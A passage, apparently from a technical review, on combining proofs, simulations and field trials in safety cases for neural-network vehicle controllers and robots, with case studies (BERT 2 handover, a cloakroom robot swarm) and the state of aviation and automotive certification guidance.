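Widening a model, however, also restricts what the controller may do. With a velocity error of 0.3 m/s, the car on a line is not allowed to stop within 0.3 m of zero, though the original rule allowed it to stop at any positive position. A verifier also has to track larger sets, which makes "unknown" results more likely. Conformance tests could have measured the mismatch beforehand for the MRZR, whose slow steering had made its verified monitor unusable on the real vehicle. But a model wide enough to cover that mismatch might have left too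 few waypoints that the vehicle could provably reach.

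## Combining the evidence in safety cases and certification

A team that wants to put a neural-network controller on a real vehicle usually has a mixture of evidence: a proof that depends on assumptions, a batch of simulated runs, a few days of field trials, and perhaps a monitor that runs while the vehicle drives. None of these alone supports the claim that the vehicle is safe to use. A safety case connects them through an argument that divides a main claim about the vehicle into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

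### A safety case for a vehicle that follows waypoints

A vehicle like the MRZR could have a neural network that drives it, a monitor that checks each command, and a fallback that brakes. The safety claim has to include the conditions of use, since no evidence could cover every road and every kind of weather. For example, the claim could be that on a flat, fenced site, in dry daylight and at up to 5 m/s, the vehicle stays inside its permitted corridor and reaches at least 99% of its waypoints within 30 s.

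| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| If the vehicle moves as the plant model allows, every command from the monitored controller keeps it in the corridor | Proof | The monitor's code differs from the proved formula |
| The vehicle does move as the plant model allows | Field trial with varied manoeuvres | Worn tyres or a heavier load than in the trial |
| If it stops moving that way, it detects this and brakes | Monitor, with separate tests of the brakes | The alarm comes too late |
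| The vehicle receives only feasible waypoints | Monitor that rejects the others | Errors in the estimated position |
| The network reaches at least 99% of feasible waypoints in 30 s | Simulation campaign | The planner's waypoints differ from the simulated ones |

The assumption that the vehicle's motion stays within the plant model's error limits links all of this evidence. The proof depends on it, the field trial tests it, and the monitor checks it during every drive. Motion in the simulator must also stay within these limits, or arrivals in simulation are poor evidence of arrivals on the site.

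Suppose the vehicle completes 600 drives of 30 s in the field trial and its motion never leaves those limits. By the 3/n rule, the team can claim that fewer than 0.5% of drives under the same conditions would exceed the limits. The theorem holds without exception within the model but guarantees nothing outside it, so the claim about the corridor now has a possible failure rate of 0.5%.

For the routes in the trial, 600 drives inside the corridor support the same 0.5% without any proof. The proof helps with other routes, because it reduces a claim about whole routes to one about single control periods. If the team moves the vehicle to a site with the same surface but different bends, the record of completed routes may no longer apply. The measurements of how the vehicle responds to each command still apply, provided the trial covered the speeds and steering angles that the new site requires.

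The real MRZR steered slowly, so it would have failed this case at the second sub-claim, and its theorems did not support the last sub-claim. Writing the case before the field trial would have shown that somebody needed to measure the steering, though it would not have fixed either problem.

### A robot that hands objects to people

A safety case also needs reasons to trust its evidence, which safety engineers often set out in a separate confidence argument. This argument might cover bugs in the verifier used for a proof, or how the team chose the starting states for a simulation campaign. Agreement between different methods can also give confidence, and *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) presents a procedure based on it. Engineers check the same requirement with several methods, look for the cause of any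 disagreement, correct the model or requirement at fault, and repeat.

They tried this on BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body that picks up an object and hands it to a person. Before letting go, it checks whether the person is looking at the object, pulling on it and touching it. BERT 2 makes these decisions with conventional code rather than a neural network, but the study is relevant here because few others report in such detail what happened when results from a proof, a simulator and a real machine conflicted.

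The main requirement was a success rate of at least 95% for factory use, or 60% for research. The team used PRISM for formal verification. PRISM is a model checker that explores every path through a model and calculates the probability of each outcome. Their simulator ran the robot's actual control code. In the experiments, ten volunteers each did ten handovers after some practice.

| Step | Success rate | What the team learned or changed |
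|---|---|---|
| First PRISM model | 100.0% | Sensor reliability was a guess |
| First simulator, 100 runs | 80% | The robot could drop the object, which the PRISM model did not allow |
| Experiments with people, 100 handovers | 88% | Two dropped objects and ten sensor errors |
| Tuned simulator, 500 runs | 87.8% | One run ended in a software crash |
| PRISM with measured sensor errors | 100.0% | The model applied the errors in the wrong way |
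| PRISM with one reading per sensor | 90.0% | Dropped objects were still missing |
| PRISM with dropped objects | 88.2% | The software crash was still missing |
| PRISM with the software crash | 88.0% | Matched the experiments |

The first disagreement led the team to change a requirement as well as a model. In the simulator, the program that checked for a successful handover began only after all three sensors had given a positive reading, so it recorded nothing if the robot dropped the object earlier. The team rewrote the check to begin when the robot grasps the object.

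The simulator was also wrong, but in the opposite direction. When tested on grasping and carrying alone, the real robot dropped the object in 3 of 100 trials, compared with 20% of trials in simulation. The team replaced default values for weights, materials and joint limits with realistic ones. They also made the simulated tracking system occasionally lose the object and lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 N to 1 N, because some volunteers had pulled too gently for the robot to detect.

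The most instructive error was in the PRISM model. Adding the measured sensor errors barely changed its result, because the model let the robot read its sensors repeatedly for up to 100 s. If each of three sensors is right 95% of the time, all three are right in about 86% of rounds, and five failed rounds in a row happen only about six times in 100,000. But the team had measured errors per handover, not per reading. When the model allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0%.

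The final agreement is less impressive than it looks. PRISM's last figure is essentially a product of four probabilities:

0.98 × 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880.

The first three come from the experiments with people and the fourth from the simulator. A model that multiplies the measured rates of each failure will almost automatically come close to the measured overall rate. The team had also tuned the simulator to the same experiments. Webster and colleagues summarise the three results as 87.9% ± 0.1%, but this range describes only how closely the tuned models match. If the handovers are treated as independent, 88 successes in 100 give a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 94%.

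This objection does not change the verdicts on the requirement. The interval lies below 95% and well above 60%, so the robot was good enough for research but not for a factory. The experiments alone would have shown that. Webster and colleagues accept that the experiments would have given a similar success rate, but argue that the agreement between methods still adds confidence. A stronger test would have been to predict a result that the team had not used for tuning, such as the success rate with untrained people, and then measure it.

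For the other requirements, each method mainly covered cases that the others missed. The volunteers were always ready to take the object, so the experiments never tested whether the robot would keep hold of it when a person wasn't ready. The simulator produced 53 such cases. Real people came within 10 cm of the robot in at least 90 tests, and the robot kept to its speed limit each time, but the simulated person never came that close. The PRISM model contained no speeds or distances, so it could not be used to check the speed limit.

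The team left some disagreements unresolved. The robot had to hand over the object if the person was ready. It failed to do so in 10 of 98 experiments but in none of 446 simulations, because the simulator's check treated a person as ready only if the sensors reported it. The robot also had to start at restricted speed. The study's text gives 78 violations in 98 experiments, but its table lists 78 passes and 20 failures, which fits better with the 63 failures in 500 simulations.

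### A swarm with a formal model built from simulations

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to five small robots that fetch items in a cloakroom. The robots wander at random until they find a carrier, then take it to a deposit area. They must never enter a red zone in front of the fire exit. These robots have no neural-network controller either.

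The team built the formal model from simulation data to make it accurate and traceable to the simulations. They ran a simple simulator 1,000 times and a detailed one ten times, for 200 s per run. They averaged how the robots behaved at each moment across each simulator's runs, sorted the resulting probabilities into five levels and built a PRISM model from them.

The robots broke the fire-exit rule in both simulators and in the physical arena. The table compares the average time each situation lasted, out of 200 s. The amber zone is a buffer around the red zone.

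| Situation | Detailed simulator, 10 runs | Real robots, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |

The PRISM analysis adds little independent support. For the detailed simulator, it found a robot in the red zone in 46 of 200 time steps, which matches the 46 s in the simulation results and presumably comes from the same data. PRISM does check every path through its model, but the model contains only simulator output averaged over many runs. If the simulators had wrongly kept the robots away from the exit, PRISM would have reported that the rule holds.

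In the physical trials, an external camera system tracked the robots, so faults in their own sensors could not hide a violation. However, the system sometimes lost sight of a robot, once for nearly 23 s. A single robot in the red zone breaks the rule, so the conclusion does not depend on agreement between the methods. The simulations revealed the problem before anyone ran the robots, but they underestimated how long it would last.

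### Does agreement count when the methods share a model?

The two studies made opposite choices about whether to build their models separately. Webster and colleagues warn that when model checking and testing both rely on a single formal model, the same modelling and coding errors can affect both. They wrote their PRISM model separately from the simulator, which is how they noticed that it could not drop an object. Generating one model from another avoids translation mistakes and saves work, but it also copies any error in the original.

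Combining methods reduces the chance of missing a fault much less when the methods share a source of error. Suppose each of two methods misses a serious fault 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If instead half of each method's misses come from an error in a shared requirement that causes both to miss the fault, and the rest are independent, both miss it about 5.3% of the time. Adding a third method with the same requirement lowers this only to about 5.0%, and adding more such methods cannot lower it below 5%.

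The proof and first simulator for the MRZR shared a mistaken assumption, whereas the separately written highway simulator exposed a mismatch with the specification.

Separate models can still share an error if they share a requirement. In the handover study, both the PRISM model and the simulator's check counted a handover as successful once the robot had properly let go, so both would have counted a success even if the person then dropped the object. People observing the experiments could have caught this, but only if they had a better definition of success than the written requirement.

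If two verifiers analyse the same equations and reach the same verdict, a programming bug in one of them is less likely to explain the verdict. However, their agreement gives no reason to believe that the equations describe the machine.

Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022) give a different reply in *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process*, where they distinguish two meanings of "corroborate". In everyday use, one piece of evidence corroborates another if the two are consistent, which is how Schwammberger and colleagues read the handover study. For the philosopher Karl Popper, a claim is corroborated only if somebody has seriously tried to refute it and failed. By that standard, a thousand simulations started from the middle of a proof's initial set add little, because nobody expected them to fail.

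The paper proposes using the proof to choose where to test for faults. Simulations should start at the edges of the proved region and push the proof's assumptions to their limits. They should also include situations in which separately proved properties may require conflicting actions. For the waypoint vehicle, that could mean steering with the largest permitted delay, or following a route on which the safety rule requires braking just when the vehicle must keep moving to arrive in time. The paper sets out a research plan and reports no experiments, so it is unknown how many extra faults such tests would find.

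Popper's criterion seems better for a safety case because it depends on what a test could have shown. It would give little weight to the swarm's PRISM result and more to the handover simulator's discovery of dropped objects. A simulator that shares the proof's equations but lets engineers test conditions outside the proof's assumptions is also useful by this criterion. For example, if the vehicle still arrives with twice the permitted steering delay, an error in the delay estimate matters less.

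### Binding aviation rules and accepted standards

An aircraft manufacturer has to convince an authority, which in the European Union is usually the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Most of what authorities have published about neural networks is either guidance or still in draft.

The EU's Basic Regulation (Regulation 2018/1139) sets safety requirements for aviation. The AI Act, which amends that regulation, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. Both laws are binding, but neither specifies how many simulated runs or which proofs a neural-network controller needs.

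Authorities accept certain standards as one way of complying with the law. The main one for airborne software is DO-178C, which sets objectives for requirements, code and tests. Its 2011 supplement, DO-333, allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests. The applicant must show that the method is sound, justify its assumptions, and still run some tests on the actual flight computer. This is the clearest case of authorities accepting proof in place of testing, but the standard was written for conventional software.

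Neural networks fit badly into that framework. In the slides *ARP6983 / ED-324*, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two aviation standards bodies, explain that people write a readable design for conventional software and can trace each piece of code back to a requirement, but nobody can trace the weights that training produces in this way. A proof under DO-333 might show that the flight computer evaluates the network correctly without showing that the network steers correctly.

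### Guidance and drafts for machine learning

EASA's fullest guidance on machine learning so far is Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or share work with them, and its examples include an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Until formal rules exist, applicants can use it to prepare for approval, and EASA can refer to it in certification projects.

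EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June, open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, the method used to train many of the controllers discussed so far, including the highway and racing-car networks. It also covers advanced automation, where the person responsible may be far away or absent.

EASA has also begun to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to bring this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. A September 2026 list of EASA's recent work mentions only the first proposal.

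These documents set goals and largely leave the choice of method open. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper, notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods meet EASA's objectives. Applicants therefore cannot look up whether a reachable-set proof is enough, or how many simulated runs could replace it, and must justify their choice of method in the safety case.

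In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) similarly suggests asking applicants where the system will operate, whether the evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions, how that evidence connects to the safety assessment, and how the operator will detect problems after deployment. For the waypoint vehicle, the last question is about the model monitor.

The same paper proposes that an AI-based tool that engineers use in their own work may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This exemption would cover a language model that searches for failing runs when it finds one, but not when the applicant treats an unsuccessful search as evidence of safety.

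EASA and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, studied proofs about neural networks in *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (2023). The network in their case study estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. They examined properties such as whether a small change in the measurements can change the estimate a lot. The network doesn't control anything, so the study covers proofs about a network alone and leaves out the closed loop. The study is research and creates no requirements.

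The most concrete standard in preparation is ARP6983/ED-324, which SAE International and EUROCAE are writing jointly. They had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but as of October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

The draft of August 2025 had two limits that would exclude most of the controllers in this field. First, it covered only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. A network trained to imitate an existing controller might therefore qualify under the first issue. SAE International and EUROCAE left reinforcement learning to a second issue, and EUROCAE expects a preliminary report on it in June 2027.

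The second limit is on how much harm a failure can do. Aviation software has levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The draft stopped at level C. A network that alone keeps an aircraft from crashing would need level A. Established practice sometimes allows a lower level for a component if an independent one protects against its failures. A conventional monitor and fallback developed to level A might therefore allow the network to be level C, but an authority would have to accept that they are independent of the network.

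The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and it favours starting with low-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, so complying with it does not earn an approval.

### An automotive standard that asks for a safety case

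UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision, makes the safety case its central requirement. It requires the manufacturer to provide a complete argument with evidence and to have it independently assessed, whereas DO-178C lists objectives that depend on how severe a failure would be. UL 4600 sets no required number of test miles and no single pass mark, so a manufacturer can combine proofs, simulations and road tests as long as the argument is sound.

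The standard also expects manufacturers to keep measuring whether that argument's claims hold after the vehicle enters service. In the waypoint example, the team claimed that the vehicle's motion leaves the model's limits in fewer than 0.5% of drives. If the monitor later detects this in 12 of 1,000 drives (1.2%), the claim is no longer credible. The team would then have to limit where the vehicle drives, or widen the model and prove the theorem again.
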